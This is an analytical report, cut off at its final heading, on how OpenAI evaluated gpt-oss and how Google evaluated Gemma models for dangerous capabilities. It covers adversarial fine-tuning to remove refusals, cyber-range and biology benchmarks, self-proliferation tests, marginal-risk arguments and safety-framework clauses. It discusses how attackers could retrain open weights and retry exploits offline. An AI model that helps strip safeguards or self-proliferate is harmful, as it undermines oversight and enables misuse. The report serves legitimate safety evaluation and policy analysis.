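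The team had no human scores for the cyber tests but expected that a security professional could solve every range and most of the challenges. It argues that a poor result strongly suggests a model lacks skills it would need to attack systems on its own, though a good result would not prove High capability. The cyber tests support a below-threshold finding better than the biology tests do, because the cyber definition of High is largely about automating attacks and gpt-oss could not complete an easy one.

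### What 367 attempts means

An attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. OpenAI therefore ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 5% chance of solving any task in a test each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 54%. It would therefore solve about 46% of the tasks within 12 attempts. As a formula, with p as the chance of success per attempt:

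pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

It would take about 28 attempts to reach 75%, and after 100 attempts the model would have solved more than 99% of the tasks.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the share solved rises more slowly with extra attempts. Suppose instead that half the tasks have a 9.9% chance per attempt and the other half only 0.1%. The average is still 5%, but 12 attempts now solve only about 36% of the tasks. The model soon solves most of the easier half, and further gains have to come from tasks it almost never solves. Reaching 75% would take about 690 attempts instead of 28.

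Wallace and colleagues used a formula that allows for this flattening. As a fraction, it is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here α describes how much each new attempt repeats the failures of earlier ones. At α = 1 the attempts are independent, and below 1 each extra attempt adds less. They fitted this curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. If p were 5%, as in the invented example, α would be about 0.56, and 367 real attempts would be worth only about 27 independent ones.

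The figure of 367 is a rough extrapolation, which the team calls naive. If the curve is based on about 16 runs per challenge, the number OpenAI gives in the model card, the estimate is for more than twenty times as many attempts as were run. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every task. If it can't solve some of them, 367 is too low, and no number of attempts might be enough. The true figure could also be well below 367 if attackers find a way to vary their attempts more.

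The team argues that needing hundreds of attempts would deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system, but that a well-resourced attacker could make them in private, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. Open weights make working in private easier. The developer of a hosted model might notice a customer attempting the same exploit hundreds of times, but someone running gpt-oss on their own machines pays only for the computing. The need for many attempts is therefore a weak safeguard against attackers who look for flaws offline, and OpenAI's definition of High includes finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically.

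The zeros on the cyber ranges also depend on the number of attempts. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 per network, a model with a 5% chance of breaking into each network would fail all 30 attempts on a given one about a fifth of the time. A zero on one network therefore doesn't rule out a small ability, but such a model would be very unlikely to score zero on all five.

### Where the study and the model card differ

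OpenAI published two accounts of these tests, the study and the model card, and they do not fully agree.

- **The model tested.** Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, while the model card gives results for the release version. They say the two have similar final capabilities but warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable.
- **The 54% baseline on ProtocolQA.** In the study, this is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In the model card, OpenAI calls it the consensus baseline and adds the median of 42%.
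- **Tacit knowledge.** In the study, the fine-tuned gpt-oss is one point ahead of o3. In the model card, o3 has the highest score.
- **Hints on the cyber ranges.** Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that hints sometimes helped. According to the model card, no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". OpenAI kept that sentence in a later web version of the card.

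The first three hardly affect the verdict. The fine-tuned model scored below both ProtocolQA baselines, so it failed whichever description is right. A one-point difference could easily come from using another version of the model.

The disagreement between OpenAI's two statements about hints matters more. A hint was a rough plan of the attack. If gpt-oss could break into a network with such a plan, a moderately skilled attacker could supply the plan and leave the work to the model. The model would still be well short of automating the whole attack, but it would be more useful to criminals than one that fails even with a plan. One of the statements must be wrong or badly worded, but it is unclear which.

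### Why OpenAI did not train for self-improvement

Wallace and colleagues say they left self-improvement out of the malicious fine-tuning because gpt-oss was not close to High in this category. They add that its normal training had already included many software engineering and research tasks, so a little more such training was unlikely to raise its abilities much.

The available scores are consistent with this. OpenAI reports 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 69.1% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The gpt-oss models came within two points of o4-mini on a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff. They were therefore only a little behind OpenAI's other models, which OpenAI also considered well short of High.

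The cyber experiment gives the second reason some indirect support. The team did run the extra training there, on another kind of task that requires using tools over many steps, and it made almost no difference. Testing self-improvement would still have been better than assuming the same result. But the threat is also less direct, since a group with a few million dollars of computing could not do much frontier AI research even with a very good assistant.

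### Which limitations could change the verdict

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills. For example, it covered code-breaking puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. They did no additional pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They therefore did not test what would happen if an attacker used it to put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Many of the scores are also noisy.

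In cybersecurity, the scaffolds are the most serious of these. gpt-oss often failed because it managed its time and tools badly, and better software can help with both. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems performed better when they kept track of progress and delegated parts of a task to other agents. Better scaffolds would probably raise the scores without changing the verdict, because a model that cannot break into an easy simulated network without help is far from automating attacks on well-defended ones.

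The conclusion about biology is less secure, because gpt-oss had already passed several expert baselines and its remaining weakness was narrow. More and better examples of protocol debugging might have got it past the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, and a company with years of laboratory records would have such examples. Additional pre-training seems less likely to help, since the team's comparison with o4-mini suggests that OpenAI's filtering had little effect on biology scores.

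Noise matters most for the same two tests. OpenAI scored models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, one per protocol. With so few questions, a score of 30% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, enough to reach the 36.4% baseline. The baseline is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores and so depends on how the best two or three did. On ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, a score of 40% would have a margin of about 9 points.

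Chance alone is unlikely to have caused the failures on both tests, especially as gpt-oss scored below even the median expert on ProtocolQA. But moderately better training and some luck in the scoring could plausibly have taken the model past one or both baselines. OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would rate a model High, so it is unclear what it would have done in that case.

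## The comparison with models already available

The Safety Advisory Group's finding was about gpt-oss alone. OpenAI also asked whether, given what other companies had released, publishing gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the frontier of hazardous biology in open models even if it was below High. OpenAI concluded that it would not. On most of its tests, at least one existing open model, with no special training, came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous.

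The comparison with models already available is an argument about marginal risk. It gives less stable reassurance than a below-threshold finding, because a model that fails the comparison can pass it two months later if similarly capable models have been released in the meantime.

### Where marginal-risk reasoning comes from

The idea predates gpt-oss. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, credits a policy brief called *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* with urging people to judge open models relative to closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned the idea into a procedure with six steps:

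1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They were responding to research that concluded open models were dangerous simply from what an open model could do. An open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, for example, but so could the internet. They judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete, but stressed that those six weren't necessarily wrong, only that the studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk.

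The comparison does not always favour open release. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from open models used to find software flaws, but a considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people were already fine-tuning to make sexual images of specific individuals.

OpenAI's comparison covers only some of these steps. Wallace and colleagues describe the attacker in detail and measure existing models, but they judge how much risk a release adds by test scores alone and hardly discuss defences. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their procedure is not a complete way to decide on a release, since it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

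Wallace and colleagues say they gave the comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publication. Presumably, an open model has no lasting safeguards to evaluate, so the remaining question is whether attackers gain anything they could not get elsewhere. That makes sense, but irreversibility is normally a reason for caution, and this approach made OpenAI rely most on other companies' conduct when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

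### How gpt-oss compared with its rivals

OpenAI used three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The results for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss were:

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
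| TroubleshootingBench | Ahead of all three, by a statistically significant margin |
| Four automated tests run with SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points ahead of R1-0528 with browsing, on average |

The TroubleshootingBench result deserves more attention than OpenAI gives it. OpenAI's model had its clearest lead over other open models in debugging laboratory protocols, the skill that the company's biology verdict depended on. The original gpt-oss also beat those models on this benchmark, so the lead did not come from the malicious fine-tuning.

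OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly in tone. The model card says that no single open model consistently outperforms the others in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that their fine-tuned model is generally the most capable, and that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability. The "no" therefore depends on the word "significantly", and OpenAI does not say how large a lead would have been significant.

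The comparison also applies only to biology. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 but not with any open model, so their claim that the release adds little cyber risk depends on gpt-oss being weak in absolute terms.

### Rivals that appeared during the assessment

OpenAI began with R1-0528 as its main comparison. SecureBio also treated it as the strongest open model available, and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. While the assessment was under way, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so OpenAI ran the new comparisons itself. OpenAI says the results confirmed that the new models were advanced enough that gpt-oss did not significantly move the frontier.

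The tests with an outside partner showed a small lead for gpt-oss, but OpenAI's own later tests made that lead look unimportant. The later tests may be right, but outsiders know least about them.

The rivals' releases raised the level of danger that was already public, which made gpt-oss look better by comparison without making it any safer. A developer asking whether its model would add to that danger can therefore turn a "yes" into a "no" by waiting a few weeks, without changing the model. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss that July, citing safety, but there is no sign that it was waiting for rivals.

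This comparison creates a worse incentive for the industry as a whole. The first developer to release a model has to justify a real increase in what attackers can do, while later developers can cite the first release to justify their own. If the first developer tested carelessly, later releases are judged against a baseline that nobody deliberately accepted.

### How fair the comparison was

The biggest flaw in OpenAI's comparison biases it against the company's own conclusion. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from them. If a rival without this fine-tuning comes close to a gpt-oss that had it, the rival would probably be at least as dangerous after similar training. The fairest comparison in the study is between the released gpt-oss, without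 browsing, and the rivals in their released form. It mostly supports OpenAI, because on most tests another open model performed at or near gpt-oss's level.

Browsing is harder to account for. On the long-form questions, gpt-oss could search the web and the three rivals could not. R1 did have a browser in the SecureBio comparison, but OpenAI says the software that connected the two introduced some uncertainty. If the browser worked badly, R1's score is too low and gpt-oss's lead of 3 to 5 points is too large. OpenAI also tested Perplexity's Deep Research as a rough guide to what browsing could add to an open model. Wallace and colleagues infer from public statements that this commercial product is based on R1 with browsing.

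The scores are also noisy. SecureBio's virology test had 101 text-only questions, and a score near 50% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Averaging four tests narrows the margin, but a lead of 3 to 5 points could still be mostly chance, or the true lead could be considerably larger.

A noisy test makes it easier for a developer to report no significant difference between its model and those already available, because a real lead can fall within the margin of error. "Within noise" on the long-form questions means that OpenAI could not tell the models apart, which is weaker than finding them equal.

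Scores also don't measure how convenient a model is to use. Wallace and colleagues mention that two models with the same score could differ in ease of fine-tuning, ease of running and how often they invent answers. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80GB of memory, so an attacker with one such chip gains much more from it than from an equally capable model that needs a whole server.

### How small steps can cross a threshold

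Even if developers accurately compare each new model with those already available, small improvements can add up to a dangerous capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 54 on a biology test marks the dangerous capability threshold and the best open model scores 40. If five developers then release open models one after another, each scoring 3 points higher than the last, the fifth will score 55 and cross the threshold.

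| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain over the original 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 15 |

Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, and if the test has a margin of error of several points, each can say that the difference is within noise. The fifth release crosses the threshold even though none of the five developers has reported a large increase.

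Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could otherwise reach High or even Critical "without any clear step change improvements". They also expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

An absolute threshold would stop the fifth release if the fifth developer has one and measures accurately. If its test underestimates the score by 3 points, the fifth model appears to score 52 and passes. Developers could also keep comparing new models with the original 40, so that the accumulated gain stays visible. OpenAI's definition of High in biology uses a fixed baseline of this kind, the tools of 2021, for every model.

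Defenders of open release can reply that this no longer helps once the fifth model is out. If a sixth developer withholds a model that also scores 55, an attacker will download the fifth one instead, while ordinary users lose a useful product. This argument is good when the two models are close substitutes, and it will apply more often as more open models are released. But it does not justify the fifth release, and two models with the same score may differ greatly in price, size and ease of modification. Developers may also be tempted to use the argument too early. A developer that expects a rival to publish an equal model next month can tell itself that going first adds only a month of risk, and the rival can reason the same way.

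### What the frameworks allow after a rival's release

Both companies have written versions of this reply into their safety frameworks. OpenAI says that if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it could lower its own requirements in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it sets three further conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
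- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to back this up.

OpenAI highlighted the clause when it announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism. The worry is understandable, because a safety commitment matters most when competitors behave badly, and this one can weaken then. The clause's conditions partly address this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

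The clause changes the safeguards OpenAI requires but not the definition of High. It played no part in the release of gpt-oss, which OpenAI considered below High. It would also be awkward to apply to an open model that is High. If a rival publishes dangerous weights and OpenAI does the same, attackers can remove the refusals from both models, and it is hard to see how OpenAI's safeguards could then be "more protective". The clause fits a hosted model much better, because OpenAI could relax a filter and still have more protection than a rival with none.

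A less visible comparison also occurs when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards on a High model are good enough. Among other factors, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other companies that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step.

Google's wording is looser. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, the company can consider other public models in assessing the remaining risk. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if this matches the security other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh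 the risks".

That last phrase amounts to an explicit route to publishing the weights of a model above a threshold, and OpenAI's framework has no such route. Google would still have to find the remaining misuse risk acceptable, but similar public models count in favour of that finding too. Google does not promise to announce that it has relied on a rival's release. It also only has to match other developers' security, whereas OpenAI has to exceed their safeguards.

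Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) already had nearly the same clause, but introduced the conditions with "for example". Google removed those words in the later version, which makes the current rule somewhat firmer. Google also measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can change how Google responds when a model reaches a threshold, but cannot change whether the model has reached it.

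Google DeepMind (2025) explains the reasoning as a collective-action problem, in which one company's security measures lose much of their social value if others don't adopt them. This is true, but it supports two opposite policies, and the frameworks allow both. A company could keep its protections while pushing for common rules, or it could drop them on the grounds that they achieve little alone.

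### The baseline in late 2026

The models OpenAI used for comparison are long out of date. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the tests:

| Source | Estimated lag of open models |
|---|---|
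| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, mid-2026 | About 2 to 3.5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

These figures predate Kimi K3, so the present gap may be smaller. The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most for safety. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests probably better show how a model handles an unfamiliar problem. The gpt-oss results fit this pattern, since the rival models scored about as well on most tests but worse on the one with unpublished protocols.

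Even the longest estimated lag is short compared with the time since OpenAI's closed models began to cross its thresholds. OpenAI first rated a model High in biology in July 2025, so with a lag of ten months, open models would have reached a similar general level by about May 2026. It first rated a model High in cyber in February 2026, and with Epoch AI's estimated cyber lag of six to seven months, open models would match it in August or September. These are rough projections from averages, and OpenAI's High ratings were partly precautionary, but it would be surprising if no open model were now at or near High in at least one category.

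There is some direct evidence in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had rated the marginal risk of open models in finding software flaws as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. That assumption is harder to defend if attackers can exploit a flaw after a fix is published but before it reaches users' computers.

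In August 2025, the threshold and the comparison with rivals both supported releasing gpt-oss. They would probably now lead to different conclusions about a new OpenAI model as capable as Kimi K3. Releasing that model would add little marginal risk, because Kimi's weights are already public. But the model could well be rated High, and OpenAI would then need safeguards that still work after someone downloads and retrains it.

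## How Google DeepMind assessed Gemma

When Google released Gemma 2 in 2024 and Gemma 3 in 2025, it also argued that each release would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models already existed. Google did not support this argument by measuring hazardous skills in those models, the way OpenAI later did for biology. It relied more on comparing Gemma with its own closed Gemini models, which it tests more thoroughly.

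The comparison with Gemini was convincing for the early Gemma models. It is weaker for Gemma 4, and Google has published no dangerous-capability results for Gemma 4 that would make up for this.

### Gemma 2 had the widest published tests

Google published results for Gemma 2 in five areas: CBRN knowledge, hacking, finding flaws in code, persuasion and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and obtain the resources to keep running. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges like those in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. It compared the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, with two Gemini models:

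| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, the easiest hacking set | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking set | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Challenges based on Hack the Box, a training site | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation, whole tasks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation, intermediate steps | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

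Gemma 2 solved about half as many of the easy hacking challenges as Gemini 1.5 Pro and almost none of the harder ones. It failed even the simplest self-proliferation task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. But it beat Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model at the start of 2024, on the easy hacking challenges and on the intermediate steps of the self-proliferation tasks. So even in 2024, a small open model could overtake a flagship on some tasks within months.

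In the other areas, Gemma 2 mostly resembled Gemini. On three of four multiple-choice tests on spotting flaws in code, it did little better than chance. In an online persuasion study, it got 34% of participants to click a suspicious link, compared with 36% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Google disclosed least about CBRN. It used its own multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, plus a separate test of chemical hazards, and described Gemma's knowledge as "low" without giving a score. Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, shortly before the release, but its safety account of Gemma 2 does not name a Critical Capability Level or describe any adversarial fine-tuning or outside testers.

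### Gemma 3 had fewer tests and an explicit reason

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains why Google's Gemma team tested less than before. The team followed the heuristic that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. It therefore ran a "streamlined set of evaluations" and reserved in-depth testing for models that might pose a heightened risk.

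The team reports two kinds of safety test. It sent the models many adversarial prompts and had human raters judge whether the answers broke Google's content policies. It also repeated the CBRN knowledge questions, because Gemma 3 had become better at science, and again judged the knowledge "low" without giving scores. It reports no tests of hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion, although the 27-billion-parameter model had improved from 20.4% to 29.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

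The team says it upheld the commitments in Google's safety framework, but it does not name a Critical Capability Level or estimate how far below one the models were. Its safety section describes no adversarial fine-tuning or outside testers, though the team acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible and so "requires rigorous risk assessment".

The heuristic also depends on test results for a stronger model, which the team does not name. Outsiders can check the reasoning only if Google publishes those results. In April 2025, a few weeks after the Gemma 3 release, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its latest model. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Google presumably judged Gemma 3 against earlier Gemini models, so the delay does not undermine its finding, but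 it shows that outsiders may have to wait for the evidence the heuristic relies on.

### What a multiple-choice knowledge test can show

In a closed-ended test, a model picks an answer from a list. This measures whether it recognises a correct fact, which is only a small part of helping someone carry out a project. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the information in such questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause harm.

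A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that cannot recognise the right answer on a list will rarely produce it unprompted, so it is unlikely to guide a novice through work that requires that knowledge. A model with a high score may or may not be able to do so. The fine-tuned gpt-oss, for example, passed most of its multiple-choice baselines in biology but none of those for debugging protocols.

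Google's result for Gemma 3 is the more informative kind, but it is hard to interpret without a number. If the questions had four options, guessing would score about 25%. Someone could describe both 30% and 50% as "low", though 50% would indicate considerable knowledge.

Google also ran the safety tests on the instruction-tuned models, which it had trained to avoid harmful answers, and does not say whether refusals lowered the CBRN scores. Refusals probably matter less on multiple-choice questions than on the long-form questions on which gpt-oss scored zero, but Google could have ruled the problem out by reporting how often the models refused.

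The larger problem is that knowledge is relatively easy to add to an open model. An attacker can connect the model to a search engine, give it textbooks or fine-tune it on scientific papers. A low score shows that Gemma 3 had little of this knowledge to begin with, but it is little evidence of how well the model would use the knowledge once someone supplied it. Only a trial with novices would measure uplift directly.

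### Why the comparison with Gemini was reasonable at first

Despite these gaps, Google had good reason to think the early Gemma models were not dangerous. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Gemma 2 27B scored 34.3%, only nine points better than guessing, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1%. A year later, Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4% and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 64.7%.

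Google's training method also made unexpected capabilities less likely. Google trained Gemma 3 using distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student can beat its teacher on particular tasks but is seldom more capable overall.

When Google tested Gemma 2, Gemini was far from being able to do serious damage. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none of the hardest hacking challenges and completed none of the self-proliferation tasks. To make Gemma 2 dangerous, an attacker would have had to bring it up to Gemini's level and then well past it. Fine-tuning can make a model much more capable, but probably not by that much when the model scored barely above chance on hard science questions.

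Comparing Gemma with Gemini justifies less testing only while Gemma remains well behind Gemini and Gemini remains well below the thresholds. Since Gemma 3, Gemini has moved much closer to at least one threshold.

### What Google has published about Gemma 4

According to Kili Technology, which sells training data services, the first Gemma 4 models came out on 2 April 2026 and the technical report followed about three months later. Google DeepMind writes in the model card that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says almost the same thing.

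The results in both documents are about content safety, meaning whether a model produces material that Google's policies forbid. They cover sexual abuse of children, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Google reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models and "minimal policy violations", but gives no figures.

Neither document reports any results on CBRN or hacking, not even from the knowledge questions that Google used for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Google doesn't name a Critical Capability Level or describe any adversarial fine-tuning or outside testing. The technical report says that the team upheld the commitments in the Frontier Safety Framework, and cites the framework's original 2024 announcement.

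Google says it ran all the tests "without safety filters", which probably means only that it switched off the separate software that screens prompts and answers in a hosted service. Unlike in OpenAI's worst-case approach, the refusals trained into Gemma 4 would still have been active, so a low rate of violations is little evidence of what the model could do without them.

The Gemma 4 report also omits the Gemma team's two earlier arguments, the heuristic about more capable models and the claim that the release would have a negligible effect on risk. Google replaced them with a stronger claim, that Gemma underwent the same evaluations as Gemini, but published less evidence for it.

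### Did Gemma 4 get the same evaluations as Gemini?

Google describes Gemma 4 as built from Gemini 3 research, so the obvious comparison is with Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025. Its safety report on that model covers much more than content policy:

- **CBRN:** multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and red-teaming by experts who compared the model's help with what people could find online. Google also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial in which novices used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models.
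- **Cyber:** 12 hard challenges, of which the model solved 11 with up to 75 attempts at each, and 13 more realistic simulated attacks, none of which it completed.
- **Manipulation:** a study with 610 participants of whether the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour.
- **AI research:** tasks that take human engineers several hours.
- **Outside testing:** independent groups in all of these areas, using methods of their own.

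Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any Critical Capability Level. However, the model passed a cyber "alert threshold", which Google sets below the critical level as an early warning.

If Google ran this programme on Gemma 4, it has not published the results. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's page of framework safety reports listed the report on Gemini 3 Pro but none on any Gemma model, and the Gemini report does not mention Gemma. Google may instead have meant only the content-safety tests that it also runs on Gemini, which would be consistent with the tests it describes for Gemma 4.

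Even the full programme would not have been enough for an open model. Google describes no adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini 3 Pro, understandably, since customers cannot download it. Google also kept extra CBRN and cyber safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, including filters on users' queries. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document on the next version, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold and kept its safeguards. Google could not impose query filters on downloaded copies of Gemma 4.

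### How far the argument still works for Gemma 4

Gemma 4 as released is probably below Google's thresholds, because Gemini 3 Pro is a stronger model and did not reach any of them. On GPQA Diamond, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, and the largest Gemma 4 model makes about twice as many mistakes. Google does not make this argument, although OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with o3.

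But the argument leaves a smaller margin than it did for Gemma 2, because Gemini is now much closer to the thresholds. In CBRN, Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the critical level, but later decided that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another.

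This happened because Google had revised its framework in between to focus on expected real-world harm rather than on capability alone. The revision may well be an improvement, but it makes the reassurance in "weaker than Gemini 3 Pro" depend partly on how Google now measures danger.

Fine-tuning could also make the smaller of the two models the more capable one in a narrow field, since a small model trained on specialist data can outperform a larger general one on the task it was trained for. Google itself adapts Gemma for biology. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs. There is no sign that CellGemma is dangerous, but it shows that training Gemma 4 on biological data is ordinary, and an assessment of the general model would need to allow for such training.

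### Whether the framework required an assessment

Google may have followed its rules without testing Gemma 4 for dangerous capabilities. In version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind promises to assess each new frontier model against its capability levels before first releasing it. It defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities are close to or exceed those of Google's other models. For other models, it says only that it "may" check whether such an assessment is necessary. Publishing a model's weights does not by itself trigger an assessment.

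This gap is odd because the framework discusses open releases elsewhere. A model much less capable than Gemini can still pose a greater misuse risk if anyone can download and retrain it. Google could close the gap by requiring an assessment for any open-weight model above a certain level of general capability.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less severe harm than the critical levels. The CBRN level applies to a model that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google released the first four sizes of Gemma 4 fifteen days before this version. The 12-billion-parameter model, which Lacombe and Martins announced on 3 June, and the technical report both came after it. Google has not said whether any Gemma 4 model reaches the new level. Strictly speaking, it has published no below-threshold assessment of Gemma 4, only a statement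 that it followed its framework.

### The warning from GPQA

Google's scores on general benchmarks suggest that Gemma 4 warranted a closer look. The table compares them with those OpenAI published for gpt-oss-120b and o3. None of the models used tools.

| Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, which can run on a phone | 43.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B, built for laptops | 78.8% |
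| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1% |
| o3 | 83.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.3% |

The largest Gemma 4 model, Gemma 4 31B, scored one point higher than o3, the closed model that OpenAI used as a ceiling for gpt-oss and that METR considered close to the High threshold. One point is about two of the test's 198 questions, and a score near 84% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Gemma 4 31B, o3 and gpt-oss-120b are therefore at roughly the same level in science, and the scores are too imprecise to rank them. The laptop model is also close to gpt-oss-120b, with about a tenth as many parameters.

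This level of general ability was enough for OpenAI to spend considerable effort trying to make gpt-oss dangerous before release. Google's own framework lists general benchmarks as part of the evidence for deciding whether a model needs a fuller assessment. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, similarly starts with cheap preliminary tests and a general capability threshold, then moves on to thresholds for particular hazards.

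GPQA does not measure biological uplift. Only about a tenth of its questions are on biology, so a model could get every biology question wrong and still score about 90%. The questions test difficult science in general, and answering them does not involve planning an experiment, finding out why it failed or explaining the next step to a novice. Google says it filtered benchmark material out of the training data, but some of the improvement in scores may come from training on similar questions.

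Much of the improvement probably comes from Gemma 4's new "thinking mode", in which the model reasons before it answers. This could make the model better at diagnosing failed experiments, the main weakness of gpt-oss in biology, or it could make little difference, since gpt-oss also reasons before answering. Only a biology test could show whether it helps, and Google has not published one.

Gemma has also improved at skills relevant to hacking. Gemma 3 27B solved 4% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of command-line work, while Gemma 4 31B solved 36%. This progress is relevant because OpenAI found that gpt-oss often failed its hacking tests by managing its tools and time badly. Terminal-Bench is not a hacking test, just as GPQA is not a biology test, but Google ran hacking tests on a much weaker model in 2024 and published the results.

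Google could still have argued that Gemma 4 added little marginal risk. In June 2026, several open models ranked above Gemma 4 31B on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. But those models had between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, while a compressed copy of Gemma 4 31B takes up about 19GB of memory. People who could not run the larger models can therefore get similar quality from Gemma. To show that this wider access matters little for misuse, Google would have to compare the models on hazardous tasks.

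### What each company disclosed

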